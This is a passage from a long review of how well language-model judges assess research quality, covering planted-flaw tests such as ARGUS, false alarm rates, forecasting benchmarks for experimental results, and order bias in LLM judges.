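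The tests use a short, made-up environmental policy study that reports supporting evidence on all eleven dimensions. Zhang and colleagues planted one flaw at a time, either by rewriting a passage or by deleting the evidence for a dimension. They counted a flaw as detected if ARGUS rated the affected dimension medium or high. In one version, outcomes began to change between the policy's announcement and its rollout, and ARGUS rated the anticipation dimension high for that reason.

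### Planted phrases that gave the answer away

In an early version of the test, the detector found 100 percent of the planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues had planted each flaw by adding a sentence that named it, for example one about "non-zero pre-period coefficients". The detector searched for the same phrases, so the score showed only that it could find text planted for it to find.

They then rewrote the planted passages to describe a flawed study without those phrases, and added an automatic check that rejects any passage containing one. Keyword search now caught only 2 of the 11 flaws. It missed every rewritten flaw, because a flawed discussion of parallel trends uses much the same words as a sound one. It also missed some deletions, because words such as "placebo" still appeared elsewhere in the study.

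The check covers only the listed phrases, so a language model might still detect other traces of the planting. The same team wrote the list of dimensions, the flaws and the clean study. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the detection rates as a measure of internal consistency, and suggest that independent experts write the flaws in future.

### Rewritten passages and deleted evidence

Zhang and colleagues compared ARGUS with simpler methods, first on the 11 flaws and then on 33 variants, three for each dimension. All the methods except keyword search used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

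| Method | Model calls | 11 flaws | 33 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0 | 18% | 24% |
| One prompt for the whole study | 1 | 82% | 73% |
| One prompt per dimension | 11 | 100% | 88% |
| Full ARGUS | up to 22 | 73% | 75% |

The language model has a clear advantage over keyword search. In a further test, both methods read the same passages, and the model caught 10 of the 11 flaws, while keyword search caught 2. But the model also rated 11 to 16 percent of the unaffected dimensions medium or high, whereas keyword search flagged none.

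The differences between the three methods that use a language model are much less certain, and none is statistically significant on the 33 variants. An earlier run of the same code ranked two of them in the opposite order. In June 2026, full ARGUS caught all 11 flaws and the single prompt caught 45 percent, but in July Zhang and colleagues could neither reproduce nor explain those figures.

Full ARGUS caught 89 percent of the rewritten flaws but only 45 percent of the 11 deletions. It abstained on every deletion it missed, because its search found nothing relevant in the short study and the second call never took place. Someone who treated every "unknown" as a warning would have been alerted to all 11 deletions. That rule is less useful on real papers, where ARGUS often abstains even when the evidence is there.

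### False alarms on the clean study

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues measured both by running ARGUS with four models on the 33 variants and on the clean study.

| Model | Rewritten flaws caught | Deletions caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 45% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 73% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 55% | 18% |
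| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 91% | 27% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 caught all 22 rewritten flaws, but in 18 cases it had also flagged the same dimension in the clean version. The planted flaw changed its verdict from acceptable to doubtful in only the other four cases.

The false alarm rates are less precise than they look. They come from only one clean study, which has three variants, so each of its dimensions is counted three times. Opus 4.8's rate of 82 percent means that it flagged 9 of 11 dimensions in a single text, and GPT-4o's rate of 9 percent means that it flagged one.

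Some of the alarms may also be justified. In one audit, GPT-4o rated the inference dimension medium because, as it correctly noted, the study does not state the number of clusters (the groups of related observations used to compute standard errors). The text is clean only in that its authors included evidence on every dimension, so a strict reader could still find gaps. A strict judge may help an author who wants a list of things to check, but a reader can't use it to decide which studies to trust if it objects to nearly all of them.

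*Tampered ML* (2026) has the model compare original proposals for machine learning experiments with tampered copies. Showing the model both versions avoids having to set a threshold, but a referee has only one version to read.

### ARGUS on real papers

Zhang and colleagues next ran ARGUS on 26 economics papers, none of which evaluates a climate policy in the narrow sense, such as a carbon price. ARGUS abstained on about 40 percent of the dimensions and rated about 44 percent high.

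Two annotators from outside the team read five of the papers to check whether people would agree with ARGUS. They labeled each dimension of each paper (55 cells in all) and then resolved their disagreements. ARGUS left 22 cells unanswered. Both annotators had found evidence in the paper for 19 of those 22, so ARGUS mostly abstained because it failed to find evidence that was there. ARGUS answered the other 33 cells, and its label was harsher than the human one in 25 and more lenient in none.

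Most of the harsh ratings have the same cause as the abstentions, which is a failure to find the relevant evidence. On the short test study, this failure led to an abstention. A full paper, however, nearly always contains some passage that shares vocabulary with the dimension, and the relevance check often labels it partly relevant. The second call then finds no evidence in that passage, which is mostly about something else, and rates it high risk because it is instructed to rate missing evidence that way. Of the 22 cells with only partly relevant passages, 20 were rated high risk.

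A model that reads the whole paper at once avoids the search, but it may not abstain when it should. Zhang and colleagues tried this approach with a prompt that let the model answer "unknown" but instructed it to do so sparingly. The model answered "unknown" once in 275 judgments.

### A correction that mostly answers "medium"

Zhang and colleagues proposed a simple correction, which changes a high rating to medium whenever ARGUS found only partly relevant passages. On the 33 answered cells, exact agreement with the human labels rose from 24 to 76 percent. The totals they report imply these counts:

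| Human label | Before: low / medium / high | After: low / medium / high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 / 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 / 1 |
| Medium | 0 / 6 / 20 | 0 / 23 / 3 |
| High | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

The human labels were "medium" in 46 of the 55 cells (84 percent) and in 26 of the 33 that ARGUS answered (79 percent). Zhang and colleagues point out that a program that always answered "medium" would therefore match 79 percent of the labels in those 33 cells, slightly more than the corrected system did.

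The rule is also hardly better than chance at choosing which ratings to change. It lowered 20 of the 25 high ratings, and 17 of those then matched the human label. Since the human label is "medium" for 20 of the 25, lowering 20 at random would have produced 16 matches on average.

Weighted kappa takes the mix of labels into account. Give each cell a penalty of 1 if the two ratings are one step apart and 4 if they are two steps apart. Then

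weighted κ = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

Before the correction, the observed penalty is 20 + 1 + 4 × 4 = 37 and the penalty expected by chance is 40.3, so weighted kappa is 0.08. After the correction, the observed penalty falls to 11, but the penalty expected by chance also falls, to 14.2, because most of the ratings on both sides are now "medium". Weighted kappa is therefore 0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.63.

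Even this figure may be optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues derived the rule from the same five papers, using an earlier set of labels that two people had produced with help from a language model. Against those labels, the rule raised exact agreement only from 12 to 36 percent. The rule was the same in both comparisons, so the larger improvement comes from the new labels. The pilot is good evidence that ARGUS is too harsh when its search fails. But only two of the 55 cells had a human label of "high", so the pilot can hardly show whether the corrected ratings distinguish weak studies from strong ones.

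### Errors planted in full papers

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in complete papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each extracted a paper's main claims and rewrote passages to undermine one of them. A fresh copy of the same model then discarded errors that seemed too easy or that it could find itself. This left 713 altered versions, each with one error, from a pool of 623 papers. Xi and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 90 percent of Gemini's errors and 97 percent of GPT-5's were valid.

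Five models then picked the passages most likely to contain an error, with up to ten guesses each. GPT-5 had the highest detection rate, at 39.1 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 19.8 percent. On the first guess alone, the five models scored between 5 and 9 percent. GPT-5 typically made nine guesses and Gemini four, which explains part of the gap between models.

The filtering makes these rates lower than they would be for errors in general. In the last filtering step, GPT-5 found and discarded 53 percent of the remaining GPT-5 errors. The score of 39.1 percent comes from errors that survived this step or the equivalent one for Gemini. Xi and colleagues did not run the models on unaltered papers, so there is no false alarm rate.

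Three studies from 2026 report higher detection rates with newer models. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics, and the best reviewing system, which uses GPT-5.5, caught 71.6 percent. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 caught 71. Models have very likely improved since FLAWS, but the studies also differ in how hard the errors are to find, which the researchers who plant them control. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made the set harder, largely by deleting text.

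Deletions are a weak point in these tests as well. Together, the systems caught 93 of Litvak's errors, and all seven they missed were deletions. Litvak had removed the details of one paper's preregistration (a public plan filed before the study) and the statement that the paper reported every measure. Without them, a careful reader would ask whether the researchers had tried several outcomes and reported the best one. To notice a deletion, a judge has to know what a good paper would contain. Similarly, a judge has to think of an unmentioned route from instrument to outcome without any help from the text.

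Combining several systems also combines their objections. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in the ten papers but made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did include unaltered copies in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and report false-positive rates below 10 percent for most systems. Opus 4.8's rate in the ARGUS test was much higher, at 82 percent, but the two studies counted false positives differently. Zubeldia and colleagues checked whether each objection to an unaltered paper was justified, while Zhang and colleagues counted every flag on the clean study as false. The errors also differ, since the sign in an equation is either right or wrong, while a case for parallel trends can be more or less adequate.

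Detection rates differed widely between models. Zubeldia and colleagues used the same one-sentence prompt to ask three models for a referee report on the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5 percent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9 percent. A detection rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and a researcher who switches models needs to measure it again.

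### Matching evidence to the right question

A judge may recognize unfavorable evidence in a paper but apply it to the wrong assumption. Kong and Li (2026) tested for this in *Same Evidence, Different Target* by keeping the evidence fixed and changing the question. In one example, a study used randomly assigned reminder letters as an instrument for installing a smart electricity meter. The letters also contained tips on saving energy, and they reduced electricity use by 4.6 percent among households that could not install a meter.

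This is strong evidence against exclusion, because the letters changed the outcome where they could not change the treatment, so the correct answer to a question about the conservation tips is "challenges". But the letters might also have led landlords to renovate, and the result does not address that route separately, so the correct answer to a question about renovation is "wrong target". A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, which it can't do by reacting to the tone of the evidence. Kong and Li wrote 49 pairs, six of them about exclusion. Two human reviewers working separately gave the same answer to 97 percent of the questions.

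Kong and Li tested three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For one of them, Qwen2.5, they checked which permitted answer the model gave the highest score. Those answers were right on both questions in only 4 of the 49 pairs, and in none of the pairs where the evidence was unfavorable.

They also trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes by the end of the prompt. It got 21 pairs right for Qwen2.5, 21 for Qwen3 and 18 for Llama 3.1. Training accounts for some of the improvement, since a similar classifier that used only Qwen2.5's scores for the four answers got 8 pairs right. The rest suggests that the hidden state contains information about which question the evidence addresses, but that the model does not use it well when it answers. On the six exclusion pairs, the classifier got two right for Qwen2.5 and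 one for each of the others.

Much larger models that reason before answering would probably do better, but Kong and Li did not test any. Their design would also suit such models, and it prevents a judge from scoring well by reacting to any text that sounds unfavorable, which is possible in tests like the one for ARGUS.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can also correctly call a study flawed without finding the flaw. The ARGUS test counts a medium or high rating on the affected dimension as a detection, whatever the judge's explanation. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used computer simulations of heat, waves and fluids to measure how often the explanation is wrong. They planted defects, such as a reversed sign, in 32 working programs, so that each program still ran but its physics was wrong. After reading each program, two Gemini models could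 run code to investigate before judging whether it was valid.

When a model correctly answered "invalid", Berman and colleagues had a stronger model compare its explanation with the planted defect. With extended reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash named none of the real defects in 31 percent of these cases and made a false claim about the code in 21 percent. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash named at least one real defect every time and made false claims in 3.2 percent of cases. A human expert reviewed 20 of the explanations and agreed with the grading model on 18 about whether they contained false claims. In the other two, the grading model judged Gemini 2.5 Flash more harshly than the expert did, so the 21 percent may be slightly too high.

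In one such case, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, ran a program whose output broke down into undefined values. It correctly concluded that the program was invalid, but it blamed the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was correct, and missed the reversed sign. The breakdown alone was enough to support that verdict. A false exclusion restriction produces no such symptom in a study's results, so a model judging an instrument must rely on its reasoning alone. A researcher who trusts a wrong reason may also fix the wrong part of the study.

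Running the code can mislead a strong model too. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted one faulty program after checking that its output matched the expected values. The program contained a spurious force, and the check tested behavior that the force had distorted.

In a separate task, eight open models compared a program with the equations, numerical output and description of the same system. They reported a disagreement in 63 percent of cases where the program had a planted defect and in 47 percent of cases where everything matched, a difference of only 16 percentage points.

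### Flaws that nobody planted

Researchers can plant only the flaws they think of, and a real study may have others. Zhang and colleagues took their flaws from the published literature, which a model has probably read, so a good score shows that the judge can apply known warnings to a new text. Litvak adds that nobody knows how common each type of error is in published papers, so a judge could have a high average detection rate and still fail on the most common type.

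Real flaws also seem to be harder to detect than planted ones. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals drawn from machine learning papers whose reviewers had scored them clearly high or low for soundness. With a standard prompt, 12 models accepted an average of 74.0 percent of the low-scoring proposals, although models did detect severe mismatches planted in sound ones. The reviewers, unlike the models, had seen the papers' results, which may explain some of the difference. But on a subset labeled by experts who saw only the proposals, the models accepted 64.8 percent of the unsound ones.

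Planting a flaw also changes only a paper's text. Deleting the robustness checks, for example, doesn't make the paper's assumptions any less true. A careful paper may still rest on a false exclusion restriction, and a planted-flaw test would use that paper as the clean version and count a correct objection to the restriction as a false alarm.

None of the eleven ARGUS dimensions is the exclusion restriction, since difference-in-differences studies do not need an instrument. Kong and Li's six exclusion pairs come closest, but their prompts include the possible route from instrument to outcome, so they do not test whether the model can identify one itself.

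## Comparison with experimental results that came later

Researchers eventually test many scientific hypotheses by experiment. They can then compare a judge's verdict with the result, which does not depend on expert opinion or on a deliberately planted flaw. The result must be published after the model's training data end, because otherwise the model may have memorized it. The test also needs a baseline, since a forecaster who knows only that most treatments help a little will often be roughly right.

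### Laboratory experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions, written by specialists, about experiments in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments come from papers that appeared after March 2025. Each question describes the setup and the measurements, then asks what happened. About 40 percent are multiple choice with three or four options, and 32 percent ask for a written answer, which another language model marks against the specialists' criteria. The other 28 percent ask for a number, which has to fall within a range the specialists consider acceptable.

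Fifteen models scored between 14 and 26 percent. A separate group of experts, answering questions in their own subfields, scored about 20 percent. If each multiple-choice question has one right option, someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got all the others wrong would score 10 to 13 percent, so the weakest models did little better than guessing. Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while background written by the models themselves usually lowered it.

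Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the questions they rated lowest to about 80 percent on those they rated highest. They must have given the top rating to at most about a quarter of the questions, because 80 percent accuracy on a quarter of them would already account for their overall score of 20 percent.

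The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever feasibility or confidence they reported, so abstaining when their confidence was low would have barely improved it. They did better on questions that experts had rated as predictable, which shows that some questions were easier, but their own ratings didn't identify which. A laboratory using such a model would do better to let a specialist decide which questions to give it.

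### Social science and economics

Results in social science look much better. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how such samples would respond to each version of an experiment's material, and used the difference between the simulated groups' responses as the predicted effect.

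The predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The correlation was also high for studies that were not public by the end of GPT-4's training data, so memory cannot explain it. *AI Forecasting*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 for an earlier version of the study. Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments at once) but still matched those of pooled expert forecasts.

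Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, but a researcher who used the doubled figure to plan a study would recruit only a quarter of the participants needed, because the required sample is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size.

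Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, directly tested how well newer models forecast effect sizes. Vivalt collected the public registrations of economics studies, nearly all randomized trials, whose results first appeared in 2026. The models read each study's plan, without web access, and forecast its effects. Vivalt then divided forecasts and results by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome to put effects on different outcomes, such as income and school attendance, on one scale.

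The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 SD.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

The last column covers the 19 papers with usable standard errors. It allows for the chance difference between a trial's result and the true effect, which would give even a perfect forecaster a small error. On that measure, the model's error is less than half that of the better baseline.

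The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result in 75 to 83 percent of cases, and errors were generally larger when the range was wider. So these models' stated uncertainty was some guide to when they were likely to be wrong, unlike that of the models in SciPredict.

Vivalt's questions may be easier than average. The main sample included only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from the registrations, mostly because the others had no unique matching result. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when plans were longer. Some results may also have leaked, although Vivalt searched for early disclosures and the forecasts still beat the baseline when up to half of the papers were removed, starting with the best predicted.

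### Machine learning experiments

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to how a research team would use a judge, because language models proposed the ideas as well as judging them. Three models suggested 288 changes to working programs for eight past machine learning competitions, then implemented them and ran the training. Five models predicted each new score from the task, the current program, the idea and the edited code. Bansal and colleagues expressed each change in score as a multiple of σ, the standard deviation of the score changes on that competition.

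| Model | R² | Predicted change per 1σ of actual change | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so the best model's correlation is 0.70. According to Bansal and colleagues, picking the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would on average capture about 70 percent of the gain from the best available idea. The ranking is therefore useful for deciding which ideas to test first, but it does not replace testing them.

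The mix of ideas probably helped the models rank them. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to lower the score, so that outcomes would spread in both directions. Ideas that are all meant to raise the score would probably be more alike and harder to rank.

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the third column that every model underestimates how much an idea will change the score, but this depends on which way one reads the graph. A forecaster with incomplete information should predict less extreme changes than those that occur, and one that used its information perfectly would have a third-column figure equal to its R². Opus 5.5's figure is 0.61, which is above its R² of 0.49. Dividing R² by this figure gives the average actual change for each σ of predicted change. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1σ, the actual gain therefore averages about 0.8σ (0.49/0.61), and for the other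 four models it averages between 0.6σ and 0.75σ. In this sense the models overstate effects here too, though by less than GPT-4 did in the survey experiments.

### Why the scores differ

Part of the gap between 20 percent accuracy in SciPredict and a correlation of 0.85 in survey experiments comes from how the predictions were scored. Suppose four experiments have effects of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a model predicts 14, 25, 36 and 47. If a prediction must be within 10 percent of the true value to count as correct, the model scores zero, even though its predictions correlate perfectly with the results. Accuracy in SciPredict was generally highest for multiple-choice answers, lower for written answers and lowest for numerical ones.

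Scores for people vary just as much. *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, from Neuroscience News, reports a test in which language models were right 81 percent of the time and neuroscientists 63 percent. Experts in SciPredict scored 20 percent. Neuroscientists are unlikely to be three times as good at their subject as chemists are at theirs, so the neuroscience questions must have been easier. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of people who answered the same questions.

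Accuracy probably depends on the subject too. A survey experiment tests how people react to a text, and a model's training data contain an enormous number of such reactions, whereas the result of a chemical synthesis may depend on details that nobody has written down. But accuracy also varies widely within a single field. In the machine learning study, Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on a competition to classify abusive comments and 0.39 on one to identify dog breeds.

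Claims about interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, are harder for language models than claims about the effect of a single factor. In its review of earlier work, *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions.

The models' age does not fully explain why the results differ. SciPredict tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, but GPT-4 is older still and did well on survey experiments. It is less clear why the models' confidence was informative in Vivalt's study but not in SciPredict. Vivalt asked for a numerical range, which may elicit more information from a model than a rating from 1 to 5, but the models and subjects also differed.

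### Ideas before and after someone carried them out

Predicting the result of a specified experiment is a narrower task than judging whether an idea is good. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed ideas from the first rating to the finished project. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. The study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. The recruits spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their idea, then wrote a short paper about it. Expert reviewers scored the papers from 1 to 10 on much the same criteria that other experts had used to rate the original ideas. Neither the recruits nor the reviewers were told whether an idea came from a human or the AI system.

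| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria. The model's ideas started well ahead and finished slightly behind, although the final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The two groups of ideas seem to have been executed comparably, since reviewers gave them almost the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. However, people spent less time on the model's ideas, 94 hours against 113.

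The reviewers' comments suggest why the early ratings were too high. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting the result would be. Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. The model's ideas also included some impressive plans that proved impractical, such as recruiting native speakers of many languages to rate the output. In six projects, all based on the model's ideas, the researchers replaced such human evaluation with automatic scoring. Leaving those six out does not change the conclusion.

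Si and colleagues found only a weak correlation, on most criteria, between an idea's scores before and after it was tested. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. Noise accounts for some of this, since there were only 43 ideas with a few reviewers each. Still, the result weakens the case for scoring LLM judges by their agreement with experts on untested ideas. A judge that matched the early ratings perfectly would have rated the model's ideas higher, and would have been no better than the experts at picking the projects that worked.

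Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, tested a language model on a similar problem. They paired two possible next steps for early versions of 26 research ideas. One was the version that the original researchers went on to carry out, which a language model summarized from the published abstract, leaving out the results. The other was an untested rewrite that the same model produced in one go. A second model judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same in both.

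The judge preferred the researchers' version for novelty, by 19 pairs to 3. On overall quality it was close to even, with 13 pairs for the researchers' version, 10 for the rewrite and 3 inconsistent. On feasibility it favored the rewrite by 16 to 8, even though the researchers had carried out their version. Letting a judge search the literature did not help. It reduced the researchers' lead on novelty to 13 against 9, because the search found related work for their specific claims, while many of the rewrite's claims were too general to match anything.

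The study shows that an idea's text gave this judge little evidence that the idea had held up in experiments. It does not show that the judge was wrong in those ten pairs, because nobody ran the rewrites and some might have worked better. The judge also did not have to say which idea someone had carried out.

### Judgments scored on later events

Carrying out ideas is expensive, so Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, score judgments against events that occur whether or not anyone runs an experiment. The model uses a fixed collection of evidence from before a cutoff date, without internet access, to answer questions about what becomes known later. In one task, it sees four papers from the same conference and year and predicts which will have the most citations. In others, it predicts which papers will win awards, what a professor will work on next and how well models will do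 on a leaderboard. The benchmark has over 30,000 questions, and new ones can be added each year without expert labeling.

Some models answered directly, while others worked as agents that could search the evidence and run calculations on it. Ye and colleagues found that working as agents helped models a lot on tasks that require gathering evidence from many documents, but helped little or inconsistently on other tasks.

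They describe the benchmark as only "semi-verifiable", because citations and awards are imperfect proxies for the quality of an idea. A false claim can attract many citations, including from critics. The citation task also supplies the authors' names, so a model could do well by favoring famous ones, even though an author's fame is a poor guide to whether a hypothesis is true.

Outside science, language models are now about as good as the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on questions about future events and found them statistically tied. Older results that show models well behind people are therefore weak evidence about current models. But such forecasting questions resolve within months, so forecasters can use the outcomes to correct their methods.

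### From testable claims to untestable ones

Later experiments never settle whether an exclusion restriction holds, so a judge's record on experiments is only indirect evidence about its verdicts on instruments. In the schooling example, growing up near a college is associated with $150 more in yearly earnings whether exclusion fails (0.2 × 500 + 50) or holds (0.2 × 750). Even perfect forecasts of such data would therefore not show whether the judge can distinguish the two cases.

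Forecasts of a different experiment could help in judging exclusion. Suppose a trial gave randomly chosen students a scholarship that affected earnings only through schooling, and the judge correctly predicted an effect of $500 a year. Together with the $150, that implies a direct effect of 150 − 0.2 × 500 = $50. The forecast would then be informative about exclusion, provided that schooling has the same effect on scholarship students as on those who grew up near a college. But a researcher who trusted the forecast that much could use it as the estimate of schooling's effect and would hardly need the instrument.

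Judges also need to be more accurate than their raw errors suggest, because dividing by the instrument's effect on the treatment magnifies any error about the direct effect. If a judge forecasts direct effects as well as GPT-6 Astra forecasts trial results, its typical error is 0.053 SD. With an instrument that shifts the treatment by 0.2 SD, that error becomes 0.053/0.2 ≈ 0.27 SD in the corrected estimate. This is larger than the typical effect in Vivalt's sample from May onward, which was about 0.2 SD (the square root of 0.040, the mean squared error from always predicting zero). Direct effects are probably smaller than the effects that researchers design trials to detect, so the errors in forecasting them may be smaller too, but nobody has measured those errors.

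Several differences make it less credible that skill at forecasting trials transfers to judging exclusion. Researchers register trials of treatments they expect to work, whereas exclusion is the assumption that an effect is absent, and in EconCausal the models seldom predicted null results correctly. A trial plan also specifies the outcome, population and period, while a disputed instrument may act through any of a dozen unnamed routes over several decades. Developers can adjust a forecaster's confidence once outcomes are known, but they cannot do this for exclusion, so a judge's stated 90 percent confidence that an instrument is valid cannot be checked against past results. In SciPredict, experts were right only about 5 percent of the time on outcomes they thought impossible to predict without an experiment, and the models did not recognize such questions. A judge with the same weakness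 would give a verdict on an instrument when it should abstain.

The transfer would be more credible if a judge accurately estimated direct effects that researchers have observed. Researchers can observe these effects when an instrument reaches people whose treatment it cannot change, such as the households in Kong and Li's example that received letters about smart meters but could not install one. They could collect such cases from studies published after the judge's training cutoff, withhold the results and ask the judge how large each direct effect was. Many of the effects would need to be near zero, so that a judge could not score well by always claiming that a direct effect exists. Researchers would also need to include unfamiliar instruments and record the judge's confidence in each answer.

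About 80 invalid instruments would be enough to measure a false acceptance rate of 30 percent to within 10 percentage points. No benchmark can test whether the judge is equally good at judging direct effects among the people whose treatment the instrument does change, so this would remain an assumption even if the measured rate were low.

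## Experiments on the judge's own biases

A researcher can test a judge without knowing the right answers. If two prompts contain the same claims and evidence and differ only in something irrelevant, such as which of two candidates comes first, the verdict should not change. If it does, at least one verdict is wrong. The test works even for untestable assumptions, although researchers have mostly tried it on chatbot answers and medical advice.

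### Order of presentation

Researchers isolate the effect of order by showing a judge two answers, then showing them again in the opposite order. *Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, used this design in a study of 21 judges from nine developers, which produced about 541,000 judgments. Seventeen of the judges were tested this way on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs labeled for objective correctness.

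| Judge | Verdicts that changed, MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so the rates may differ in normal use. They also report a position bias, which is harder to interpret than the flip rates. It is the distance between one half and the share of wins that go to the first position. For Qwen 3 8B it is 0.192, which seems inconsistent with the table. If a pair's winner stays the same when the order is swapped, each position gets one win, and if the winner flips, one position gets both. Without ties, the bias therefore cannot exceed half the flip rate, or 0.095 for Qwen.

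A judge that compares proposed instruments in pairs could prefer one because of its place in the prompt. Judging each pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie guards against this, but doubles the number of model calls. Order could also affect verdicts on a single instrument, because the argument for the exclusion restriction may come before or after the objections. The swap test on pairs does not measure that effect.

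### Consistent and still biased

Norman and colleagues also repeated each comparison three to five times without changing anything. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed almost one in five of its verdicts. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent across repeats but useless. Some of the consistency also comes from running the models at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next word.

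*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses measurement theory to distinguish random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. Suppose a judge's score for an instrument is always 1 point too high and also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 25 runs reduces the random part to 0.5/√25 = 0.1 but leaves the score 1 point too high. If a judge calls an instrument valid in all 25 runs, the last 24 therefore add little evidence about exclusion.

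Some reliability statistics depend mostly on the responses under review rather than on the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed one of these, a standard coefficient of internal consistency, for yes-or-no verdicts. The coefficient was 0.522 for verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors.

### High agreement and low kappa

Ties probably explain the gap of 34 to 41 percentage points between raw agreement and Cohen's kappa on MT-Bench. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. The gap is too large for balanced labels to explain.

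Take 100 pairs. People prefer answer A in 40, prefer B in 40 and call 20 a tie. A judge never calls a tie, picks A and B equally often, and matches people on 34 of the 40 pairs in each of the first two groups. Its raw agreement without ties is 68/80, or 85 percent. Over all 100 pairs, it agrees on 68. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40, so

κ = (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.47

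This is close to the kappa of 0.48 reported in the study for the same raw agreement. Without the 20 ties, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70. In this example, the correction for chance therefore accounts for 15 points of the gap, and the ties account for the other 23. On RewardBench, where each pair has one chosen and one rejected answer and there are no ties, the gap was only 6 to 21 points.

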